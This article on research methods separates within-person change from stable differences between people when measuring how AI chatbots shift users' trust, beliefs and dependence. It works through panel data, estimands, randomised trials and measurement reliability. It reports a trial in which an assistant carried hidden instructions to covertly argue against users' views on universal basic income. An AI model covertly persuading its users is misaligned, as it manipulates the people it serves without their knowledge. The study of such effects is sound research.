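# Separating within-person change from stable differences between people when measuring how AI assistants shift users' beliefs

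## Stable differences, within-person change and the effect to be estimated

Frequent users of AI chatbots tend to trust AI more, and expect more good from it, than people who use them rarely or never. Chatbot use may have caused part of that gap, and part may have existed before any of them used one. Separating within-person change from stable differences between people means telling these two parts apart. The same problem arises wherever researchers study a habit that people choose, such as exercise or smartphone use. Most methods for doing this need longitudinal data, meaning repeated measurements of the same people.

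Frequent AI users trust AI far more than people who never use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 US adults, found that 80 percent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 73 percent of weekly users, 56 percent of occasional users and 20 percent of people who never used it. In a July 2025 YouGov poll of 1,500 US adults, 82 percent of those who used AI three or more times a week had at least some trust in it, compared with 69 percent of all AI users. In a strict sense, trust is a user's willingness to accept what an AI system says or does without checking it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, with a question about behaviour. Among people who used AI several times a day, 58 percent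 had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

Neither YouGov nor NORC had the data to show that using AI makes people trust it more. YouGov concluded that "the more people use AI, the more they come to trust it", but its figures come from a single day. NORC wrote that trust and use reinforce each other and that familiarity appears to build confidence, but only the last of its three 2025 polls asked about trust. People inclined to trust machines have an obvious reason to take up chatbots early and use them daily, so both organisations could have found the same percentages even if no chatbot had ever changed anyone's trust.

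Repeating a survey is less useful if it reports only totals, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026. The share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent, while the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, so the steady total is weak evidence that using AI has no effect on confidence. To find out which people changed their views, a researcher has to follow the same individuals over time.

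A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, and each round of measurement is called a wave. The lag is the time between measuring the supposed cause and measuring the supposed effect. Here the supposed cause, or exposure, is some amount and kind of chatbot use over some period. A confounder is a cause of both the exposure and the outcome. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, widens the term to include variables that affect the outcome and vary with the exposure without causing it, and divides confounders into those that can change from wave to wave and those that stay the same.

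Education is a plausible time-invariant confounder, one that does not change during the study. In NORC's November poll, 78 percent of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives and 61 percent trusted it, compared with 50 and 41 percent of people with a high school education or less. A new job would be a time-varying confounder if it brought both a chatbot licence and colleagues who praise the chatbot.

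A between-person difference is a difference between people's usual levels. Within-person change is movement of one person's score away from that person's usual level. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) illustrates the two with talkativeness. Talkative people may be happier than quiet people, and a given person may be happier on days when she talks more than usual, but either can be true without the other.

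### A three-user example

Suppose three people report their weekly hours of chatbot use and their trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three weekly waves.

| User | Hours in waves 1, 2, 3 | Trust in waves 1, 2, 3 | Average hours | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 40, 38, 36 | 2 | 38 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 60, 58, 56 | 5 | 58 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 80, 78, 76 | 8 | 78 |

If an analyst ignores which scores belong to which person and fits one straight line through all nine points, the pooled slope is +5.8, so each extra hour goes with 5.8 more points of trust. Averaging each person's waves first leaves three points, and the line through them rises by 20 points of trust for every 3 hours, a between-person slope of about +6.7. To find the within-person slope, the analyst subtracts each person's own averages from that person's scores. All three users then have identical figures, with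 hours of −1, 0 and +1 around their usual level and trust of +2, 0 and −2. The within-person slope is −2 because each person's trust fell by two points every time they used the chatbot for an hour more than the week before.

The pooled slope is an average of the between-person and within-person slopes, weighted by their shares of the variation in hours. The squared distances of the nine hours figures from their overall mean of 5 add up to 60. Differences between the users' averages account for 54 and movement around those averages for 6, so the pooled slope is 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.8. When people differ from one another far more than any of them varies from week to week, a pooled analysis in effect compares different people, however many waves it contains.

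Real data show this pattern too, though less neatly. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that people reported more loss of interest, a symptom of depression, when they used fewer different apps than they usually did. When people were compared with each other, the association had the opposite sign and was not statistically significant. In a starker example that Usami cites, intense exercise brings on heart attacks in some people, although routine exercise is associated with a lower risk in most.

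### Potential outcomes

So far, the −2 only describes how the hours and trust moved together. To ask whether the hours caused the fall in trust, we need a definition of cause, and the usual one in this literature comes from the potential-outcomes framework.

Take one user and one week. Let Y(1) be her trust on Sunday if she uses the chatbot for five hours during the week, and Y(0) her trust on the same Sunday if she does not use it at all. The effect of those five hours on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever comes about, so nobody can observe the difference. Averages over many people are more tractable. Write E for an average, A = 1 for people who used the chatbot and A = 0 for people who did not. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | A = 1], the average trust that users would have had without the chatbot, splits the gap that a survey observes into two parts:

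E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The first term on the right is the average effect among those who used the chatbot, which *Causal Inference* (2025) calls the effect of treatment on the treated. The bracket is the gap in trust that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had used it. NORC's daily users and never-users differ by 60 percentage points in their trust in AI. That whole gap is an effect of use if, without daily use, the daily users would have been as distrustful as the never-users, and none of it is if 80 percent of them would have trusted AI regardless. The poll is compatible with both cases and with any mixture of the two.

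The split depends on an easily overlooked assumption called consistency, which is that the trust researchers record for a user equals the potential outcome under the exposure named in the definition. This assumption can fail when one label covers several exposures. The textbook example is the effect of obesity on health. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise or, as Rohrer and Murayama point out, the loss of a limb, and the consequences for survival differ. Some epidemiologists conclude that "the effect of body weight" has no definite meaning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl disagrees and holds that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can specify an intervention. Even on Pearl's view, an analyst who wants to estimate the effect must know how the variables are connected, and researchers usually know little about this for psychological variables.

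Hours of chatbot use have the same problem. Among employed US adults, 31 percent told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires AI. An hour of use required by an employer may well affect trust differently from an hour that someone seeks out late at night for company. If so, an average effect over both would not describe either kind of use.

### What within-person data contribute

Rohrer and Murayama argue that within-person data can be very helpful for causal inference but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They reject the assumption that the within-person slope gives the causal effect and that only the between-person slope is contaminated.

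Such data are not necessary to estimate an average effect, because a comparison between people can recover it if the people are comparable. When people are randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, the two groups have the same expected Y(0), so the bracket in the equation above is zero and the difference between group means equals the average of the individual effects. One measurement per person is then enough to estimate the average effect, but not the effect on any particular person. Without random assignment, a comparison between people can in principle still yield an average effect, but only on the strong assumption that the researcher has measured and adjusted for every confounder.

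Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used random assignment in a way that bears on whether people use AI because they already trust it or come to trust it through use. In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience. Only those who had preferred AI rated AI support as superior, which reflects a prior difference between people. But talking with the AI also changed participants, making them more willing to choose it in future whatever their initial preference. Selection and influence both operated in the same sample, so it may be more useful for surveys to estimate how much each contributes than to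 decide between them. However, participants stated their willingness immediately after the conversation, so this result does not show whether the change lasts.

Within-person data are not enough to establish cause, because people do not change their habits at random. Rohrer and Murayama give the example of a party that makes a person both more talkative and happier that day, so her talkative days differ from her quiet ones in other ways too. For a chatbot user, the equivalent might be a deadline, which increases use and also leaves less time to check the answers. Measuring trust a week later and adjusting for this week's trust may not help. If the deadline raises use immediately but weakens the habit of checking only over several weeks, this week's trust does not yet reflect the deadline's influence, and the association between this week's use and next week's trust remains confounded.

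The three users show how misleading the result can be. Their hours rise by one in each wave, so use and time increase together. Suppose that bad press about chatbot errors lowered everyone's trust by three points a week, and that each extra hour of use raised trust by one point. Trust would then fall by two points a week in all three people, exactly as in the table, although the effect of use is positive. A fourth user whose hours stayed level would reveal the decline caused by the press, since her trust would fall by three points a week.

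Shared drift of this sort is common when people get to know a new system. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalised chatbots over successive sessions. As the sessions went on, participants reported feeling closer to the chatbot and volunteered more information to it. The researchers made no causal claim about this link. Either change might cause the other, or both might simply come with practice.

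People's state of mind can also affect how much they use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, found evidence that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in social chatbot use. A within-person association between loneliness and chatbot use in the same week would therefore reflect this influence as well as any effect of the chatbot on loneliness.

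Within-person data are still valuable because a cause that never varies within a person cannot explain why that person's scores vary. Subtracting each user's own average removes the influence of stable traits such as schooling, temperament and general trustfulness, including traits the researcher never thought to measure. No list of control variables in a one-off survey can do that. However, the method works only if each trait has the same influence throughout the study, a condition that often goes unstated. If bad press lowers trust more among well-educated users than among others, education affects how much users' trust changes, and subtracting averages does not remove that effect.

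Repeated measurement can also show how an effect builds up or fades and, with stronger assumptions, how much effects vary between people. But a user who spends seven hours a week with a chatbot in every wave contributes nothing to a within-person slope, so the estimate describes people whose use changed during the study, and they may not be typical of users in general. Rohrer and Murayama claim only that observational panel data with a suitable model may often give answers that are "less wrong" than a single survey would, other things being equal.

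### Writing the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. A model will produce a coefficient for almost any pair of variables, so a researcher who starts from the model may estimate something that doesn't answer the research question. On this view, chatbots have many effects on belief rather than one, and two studies that seem to contradict each other may have estimated different effects.

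A usable estimand for chatbot influence specifies five things. One is the exposure, defined as a contrast between two specific alternatives. "More use" is too vague, and so is "use" if different kinds of use have different effects. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, treated conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing, programming, organising data and translation as separate exposures. In the monthlong study by Shi and colleagues with 981 participants, daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal. A single estimate of the effect of "chatting daily" would have hidden this difference by averaging across personal and other conversations.

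The estimand must also specify the belief, the scale used to record it, the period of exposure and the population. The average effect among people who already use chatbots heavily can differ from the effect that the same use would have on people who avoid them. A regulator worried about heavy users needs the first effect, while someone planning to introduce chatbots in every school needs something closer to the second. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, add that effects vary over time even for the same person, so an average effect is specific to a time as well as to a group. This matters in chatbot research because the product may be a different version from one wave to the next. The paper also shows that different estimands can have opposite signs, even for one fixed sample in a randomised experiment with a correctly specified model.

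The fifth thing to settle is timing. An immediate effect appears in the same session or on the same day, a lagged effect appears after a stated interval, and a cumulative effect results from a whole sequence of exposures. Suppose, for example, that an extra hour of use raises trust by 4 points that week and that half of any gain remains from each week to the next. The immediate effect is 4 points, and the lagged effect one week later is 2. If the user keeps up the extra hour every week, the cumulative effect by the fourth week is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 points, and it approaches 8 as the weeks continue. All three answers are correct, so readers may mistake one for another if a paper calls it only "the effect on trust".

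Vague questions about opinions, trust and dependence might be made precise by defining each term. Dependence, for example, means difficulty doing without the AI system, which differs from using it frequently.

| Outcome | Vague question | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Do chatbots change people's political views? | Among adults who use a chatbot at least weekly, how much does one ten-minute conversation with it about rent control change support for rent control, on a 0–100 scale filled in straight afterwards, compared with ten minutes of conversation about cooking? |
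| Trust | Does using AI make people trust it? | Among people in their first three months of chatbot use, how much does using it for five hours of factual questions in one week, rather than two hours, change the share of its answers that they accept without checking in the following week? |
| Dependence | Are people becoming dependent on chatbots? | Among adults who have just begun to discuss personal matters with a chatbot, how much do thirty minutes of such conversation a day for six months, rather than ten minutes, change the difficulty they report in going two days without it at the end of those six months? |

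The question about opinions concerns an immediate effect, the one about trust a lagged effect, and the one about dependence a cumulative effect. Each effect rules out some study designs. A single laboratory session can answer the question about rent control but not the six-month question. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that participants' beliefs shifted after they read AI answers, but acknowledges that it leaves open whether the shifts persist or would grow with repeated exposure to consistent answers. A panel with monthly waves is poorly suited to the question about rent control if most of the shift fades within days. A model that yields one week-to-week coefficient does not by itself answer the question about dependence, which compares two whole sequences of use.

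### Effects slower than the study

The period named in the estimand also limits what within-person data can show. Suppose that heavy use raises trust by half a point a month, and that user C took up the chatbot two years before the study began, while user A started in the week of the first wave. By the first wave, C has gained 12 points. Over the three weekly waves, heavy use raises C's trust by only about another quarter of a point, too little to detect on most questionnaires. The earlier 12 points are part of C's average, so subtracting that average removes them along with the effects of C's schooling and temperament.

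A stable difference between people is therefore any difference that did not change during the study, and some of it may have built up through earlier chatbot use. One reason Rohrer and Murayama give for why within-person and between-person associations diverge is that the causal effect may take longer to unfold than the study lasts, or the exposure may hardly vary during it. In either case, the within-person slope can be near zero even though use has changed people a great deal. The between-person slope includes the slow effect, but it also includes every prior difference between light and heavy users, and researchers cannot separate the two with these data.

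This is one source of a long argument in psychology over panel models. In *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, Hamaker (2023) notes that defenders of the older cross-lagged panel model, which leaves people's stable levels in the data, point to the many psychological theories about longer-lasting differences. One such theory would be that years of chatbot use make people more credulous. The objection is a fair criticism of short studies, but leaving stable levels in the data also leaves in the credulity that people had to begin with. A better remedy is to enrol people before they start using a chatbot, or at a known point soon after, and to follow them for as long as the effect is supposed to take.

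## When chatbot use can be randomised

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of self-selection by randomly assigning people to exposure groups. Nothing about a person can then influence which group they join.

Random assignment deals with stable and changing confounders at once. Schooling and general trustfulness have the same expected distribution in every group, whether or not anyone has measured them, and so do events that have not happened yet. If one participant in fifty is going to change jobs in the third week for reasons unrelated to the trial, each group should contain about the same share of such people. Bad press about chatbot errors will reach all the groups alike. Researchers can therefore compare the groups without subtracting personal averages or adjusting for measured confounders.

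Random assignment balances the groups only on average across many possible draws, so a small trial can still put more of the unusually trusting people in one group by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by sorting similar participants into blocks and randomising within each block. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used this method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, sorting 3,160 American voters into 158 blocks of 20 based on their earlier attitudes, their trust in the chatbot and how much they had used it.

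### Assigning use or no use

The most direct design gives a chatbot to one group and something else to the other. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked 183 people recruited online to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants answered questionnaires on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported more desire for company and support on day 7 (an average of 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and on day 14, but the difference was gone by day 21.

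The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With 78 people finishing in the chatbot group and 77 in the other, it had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) or more. The SD measures how widely people's scores spread.

A common weakness of such trials is that people may ignore the instruction to use a chatbot, or the control group may use one anyway. It is safest to compare the groups as assigned, whatever people then did, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Excluding people who didn't comply would undo the randomisation, since those who follow a daily instruction for three weeks differ from those who don't. Guingrich and Graziano largely avoided the problem by checking time-stamped screenshots, and participants did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

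Dropout is harder to deal with because the missing people have no final score to compare. Twelve people left the chatbot group and 16 left the word-game group, and the researchers analysed only those who finished. Although these numbers are similar, the people who left may differ between the groups. For example, people might have left the chatbot group because it made them lonelier and the word-game group because they were bored. With this much dropout, the possible difference between the groups in a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone feels lonely on most days, spans about 30 percentage points, even before sampling error.

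Prescribed use may also differ from use that people choose. Guingrich and Graziano's participants earned bonuses of up to $10 a week for talking to Replika and followed a request not to tell it anything sensitive. In a trial with existing users, the no-use group must stop using the chatbot, so the trial estimates the effect of stopping, which need not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

### Assigning how the assistant behaves

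Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and randomise how it behaves. This makes compliance easier, because the software delivers the exposure, and participants need not know which version they have. But the trial compares only versions of the chatbot, so it cannot measure the effect of using any of them rather than no chatbot.

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a questionnaire. Reported closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session and ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by 0.14, and neither rate of increase differed significantly between the groups. Without the unpersonalised group, a researcher could have attributed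 all of these increases to personalisation. The paper attributes them to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but everyone had the same number of sessions, so the evidence for this explanation is a change over time rather than a randomised comparison.

Personalisation had few effects. It did not significantly change how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted in a test of over-reliance, or how much they regretted sharing information. In exploratory analyses, participants became more accepting of seeking advice from chatbots over the five days, by 0.17 points on average. But those with personalised chatbots ended 0.15 to 0.22 points lower on this measure than those without, after adjusting for starting scores. Looking only at the change over time would have suggested the wrong direction for the effect of personalisation.

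Participants with personalised chatbots were also less inclined to take the advice after the first session, by 0.34 points in the group whose chatbot used conversation summaries. But that chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. The researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise, which the unpersonalised version lacked, may explain the difference. Randomisation showed that the personalised chatbot had an effect, but not which of its features caused it.

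Velez and colleagues ran a longer trial in more natural conditions. They built a general-purpose assistant and let people use it for four weeks before assigning them to groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 used an ordinary version throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

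Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD in the intended direction (95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden effect was building up. Much of the gap came from lower exposure. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the passages about it were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one. A laboratory trial that makes people discuss a topic estimates the effect of a conversation that often doesn't happen in ordinary use.

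In this trial, about 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of different groups. The setting was still partly artificial, because participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They were also a select group, because the researchers invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand.

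### When participants choose how much to use

Randomisation protects only the comparison between assigned groups from confounding. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They asked participants to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbot modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or impersonal), making nine groups of roughly 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

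The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these four outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The amount of use was not randomised, so the trial does not establish that heavy use is harmful.

Both results can appear even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose half the participants are going through a lonely month and would use any chatbot for 20 minutes a day, while the others would use it for five. Random assignment puts the same mix into every group, so the groups finish equally lonely. Within each group, though, the 20-minute users are lonelier than the five-minute users. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would help, but not if some people became lonelier in the second week and used the chatbot more as a result.

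The opposite explanation fits the results equally well. If every extra minute of chatbot use made people lonelier regardless of voice or topic, the conditions would still look alike and heavy users would still do worse. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the lack of differences between conditions is not evidence that using one is harmless. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to randomise how long people use the chatbot, for example by assigning different daily limits.

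The monthlong study by Shi and colleagues also had 981 participants and probably used the same trial. It found that personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI. If the trial was the same, the assigned conditions may have affected an outcome other than these four.

The same caution applies to anything else that participants bring to a trial or develop during it. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their relationships (correlation 0.52). They propose that chatbots influence human relationships through being seen as humanlike. However, they did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People who attributed human qualities to the word games also reported larger social effects from playing them (correlation 0.33), so part of the pattern may reflect a general tendency to give strong answers. Seeing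 Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on a separate scale of social health.

Velez and colleagues show a better way to study differences in exposure. They replayed each person's pre-trial conversations through the persuasive version of the assistant, counted how often it would have brought up basic income, and split participants into thirds by that count. Because the count used only information from before random assignment, the randomised comparison remained valid within each third. During the trial, treated people in the top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on attitudes was no larger in the top third. This is some evidence against a simple dose effect, though people who often discuss money and jobs may also be harder to persuade about basic income.

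### Encouraging use

When researchers cannot assign chatbot use, they may still be able to randomise encouragement to use it, such as a free subscription or weekly reminders. In this "encouragement design", participants decide how much to use the chatbot, but the encouraged group should use it more on average.

Suppose that reminders add 2 hours of use a week and move the group's average belief by 0.05 SD. If the reminders changed the belief only by changing use, the effect for those they moved is:

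0.05 SD ÷ 2 hours a week = 0.025 SD per weekly hour

This calculation is called the Wald ratio. It uses only the difference in hours that the random reminders created, so people's reasons for choosing to use a chatbot do not confound the estimate, as they would in a simple correlation between hours and beliefs.

The main condition is the exclusion restriction, under which encouragement affects the outcome only through chatbot use. Suppose the wording of the reminders moved the belief by 0.02 SD, even among people who ignored the chatbot. Only 0.03 SD would have come through use, and the true effect would be 0.015 SD per hour, so the ratio would overstate it by two-thirds. This is a serious risk for studies of trust, since a message recommending a chatbot may itself make people trust it. Plain reminders that make no claims about the chatbot's quality are safer. The usual interpretation also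 requires monotonicity, meaning that the encouragement made nobody use the chatbot less.

The ratio describes only people whose chatbot use changed because of the reminders. Someone who would use a chatbot for ten hours a week with or without reminders contributes nothing to it, and neither does someone who refuses to use one. Someone whose weekly use rose from zero to four hours counts for more than someone whose use rose from four to five. The result may not apply to habitual heavy users, and multiplying it by 20 to predict the effect of 20 hours a week would assume that every hour has the same effect.

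Encouragement designs also need large samples, because encouragement usually changes behaviour only a little. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 SD. Measuring the belief beforehand and adjusting for that score reduces this to about 2,300 per group if the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8.

Velez and colleagues used the same ratio to allow for incomplete exposure, although they did not randomise encouragement. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD, and the published estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD. This is the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment. It is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so lack of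 exposure only partly explains the small result. The exclusion restriction could fail if the hidden instruction also affected the assistant's answers about taxes or jobs in conversations that never mentioned basic income.

Their trial also suggests how an encouragement might work. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60 percent over the last three weeks. They estimate that reaching this level at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. Everyone received these features, but the researchers could have used them as an encouragement if they had given them to a random half of each group.

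### Randomising the same person repeatedly

Most trials assign each person to a condition once. If researchers randomise the same person again every day or week, they can compare that person's periods under different conditions, so stable differences between people do not affect the comparison. Confounders that change over time, such as how busy or lonely someone is, also balance out because each period's condition is assigned at random. In ordinary within-person data, chatbot use can vary with whatever else is happening in someone's life.

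*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used a short version of this design. Each of its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI reply. Across 24 trials in random order, each person saw replies that varied in detail (low or high) and in how confident they sounded (low, medium or high). Detailed replies with medium confidence produced the largest overall changes. Highly confident replies also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but less often made them change sides.

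Every trial used a different claim, which limits carryover, the influence of one period's exposure on the next. Carryover is a bigger problem when researchers measure the same belief every week. In the previous section's example, an extra hour of use raises trust by 4 points that week, and half of any gain remains from each week to the next. If someone alternates between weeks with and without the extra hour, trust settles at 5.33 points above its starting level in the weeks with it and 2.67 points above in the weeks without. The difference is 2.67 points, well below the true immediate effect of 4.

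Tossing a coin each week to decide whether to add the extra hour solves this. Weeks with and without the extra hour then follow the same mix of earlier weeks on average, so the carryover cancels and the expected difference is 4 points. Comparing weeks by the previous week's toss gives the lagged effect of 2 points. A researcher could similarly switch a chatbot's memory feature on or off at random every Monday for ten weeks. The design suits effects that appear quickly and fade, but is poorly suited to dependence, which may take months of unbroken use to develop.

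### How much of the shift remains

Many persuasion trials measure beliefs only once, right after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which recorded belief changes in 1,035 people, acknowledges that it cannot distinguish lasting change from temporary compliance. Several recent trials did contact participants again.

Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers experiments in which UK adults discussed political issues with a chatbot, and reports a follow-up after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss UK policies with an AI system or a human persuader, while a control group discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot. *General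 Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI could make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

| Study | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 14 days | All of it (0.187 scale points both times) |
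| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 3 weeks | 60% (0.168 SD, then 0.101 SD) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% (12.9 points, then 1.9 points) |

Some of these percentages are imprecise. The confidence interval for the three-week effect on views of social media runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 SD, so the initial shift may have mostly faded or not faded at all. The interval for the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found months later runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so that effect was probably small but above zero. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human.

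Political persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, only 1 percent would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 percent left after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the trials used different issues and AI models. The effect on intellectual humility may have lasted because it is a different kind of change, or only because the follow-up was short. Participants may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for and given them both times.

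A lasting change in attitude need not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between persuasion strategies' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3 percentage points of a £1 bonus, but they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

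### When an observational panel is still needed

These follow-ups mostly measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts, not what years of regular use do. A long trial is difficult because people encouraged to use a chatbot lose interest and people in the control group start using one. If the gap in use between the groups shrinks from 2 hours a week to half an hour, the difference in beliefs that current use produces between them shrinks to a quarter, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people. A panel study can follow people for as long as they keep answering, but researchers then have to deal with confounding by other means.

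Some exposures are also unethical to assign. A researcher cannot instruct isolated teenagers to rely on a companion chatbot for a year to see whether they become dependent on it. Randomising a protective feature, such as a reminder to take a break, may be acceptable, but that answers a narrower question.

Observational data also show how often an exposure occurs outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite figures indicating that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with the chatbot Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. A trial can estimate the effect of such a conversation, but estimating the effect on the electorate also requires knowing how many people have these conversations and who they are.

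Randomising the chatbot does not randomise the changes in perception and behaviour that follow. In *Tailored to you*, closeness and disclosure rose together, and the paper suggests that future studies use cross-lagged panel models to test whether changes in perception predict later changes in behaviour. This analysis would be observational even within a randomised trial, because the trial would not randomise closeness or disclosure.

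## Measuring chatbot use, beliefs, trust and dependence repeatedly

A panel study can detect a change in someone's trust or dependence only if its questions are sensitive to that change. Questions that work well in a single survey may not be, because a single survey only needs questions that distinguish between people.

A panel run from Tübingen, Germany, illustrates many of the difficulties, partly because the researchers published their questionnaires, data and scoring code, along with notes on what went wrong. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, documents six waves, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The participants were US adults who used AI or were open to using it.

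### Ranking people and registering change

The Tübingen researchers asked how often people had used AI over the past two months, with answers from "never" to "several times a day". This scale separates heavy users from light ones, but someone who goes from three uses a day to thirty gives the same answer twice. The two-month period is a good choice because it matches the gap between waves. People asked about their use "in general" would be more likely to repeat their previous answer.

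The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of a measure's variance that lies between people. For the three users in the first section's table, it is 0.90 for hours and 0.99 for trust. A high ICC means there is little within-person variance to analyze. A low ICC does not necessarily mean that people changed much, because within-person variance includes random error, such as ticking 4 instead of 3 in a hurry, as well as real change.

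Reliability is the share of variance that reflects something real rather than random error. Suppose that trust scores have a variance of 100, of which 75 comes from stable differences between people, 12 from real movement within people and 13 from error. In any one wave the reliability is (75 + 12) ÷ 100 = 0.87, which most researchers would consider good. For movement within people it is only 12 ÷ (12 + 13) = 0.48, so more than half of the apparent change is noise. Researchers can get the same answer from two waves, if reliability and variance are equal in both:

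reliability of change = (reliability − r) ÷ (1 − r) = (0.87 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.48

r is the correlation between the scores in the two waves, and it equals 0.75 if the real movements in one wave are unrelated to those in the next.

The variance split is invented, but the 0.87 is realistic. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Database API Reference* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.89 for the eight-item Tübingen trust scale, depending on the wave. Alpha estimates reliability from how strongly people's answers to different items correlate on one occasion. It mostly reflects differences between people, so a high alpha does not show that a scale measures change well.

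This kind of noise can hide a real effect. If an exposure's within-person scores have a reliability of 0.48, random error shrinks a simple within-person slope to 48 percent of its true size. Random error in the outcome makes the unstandardized slope less precise but does not shrink it.

### Whether the questions keep their meaning

Even a reliable scale misleads if its items come to mean something else. Measurement invariance is the condition that the items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every wave. For one trust item, the usual model is:

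answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how strongly the answer varies with trust, and the intercept is the answer expected at a fixed reference level of trust. The Tübingen trust items suggest how each level of invariance could fail.

| Level | What stays the same | Hypothetical failure |
|---|---|---|
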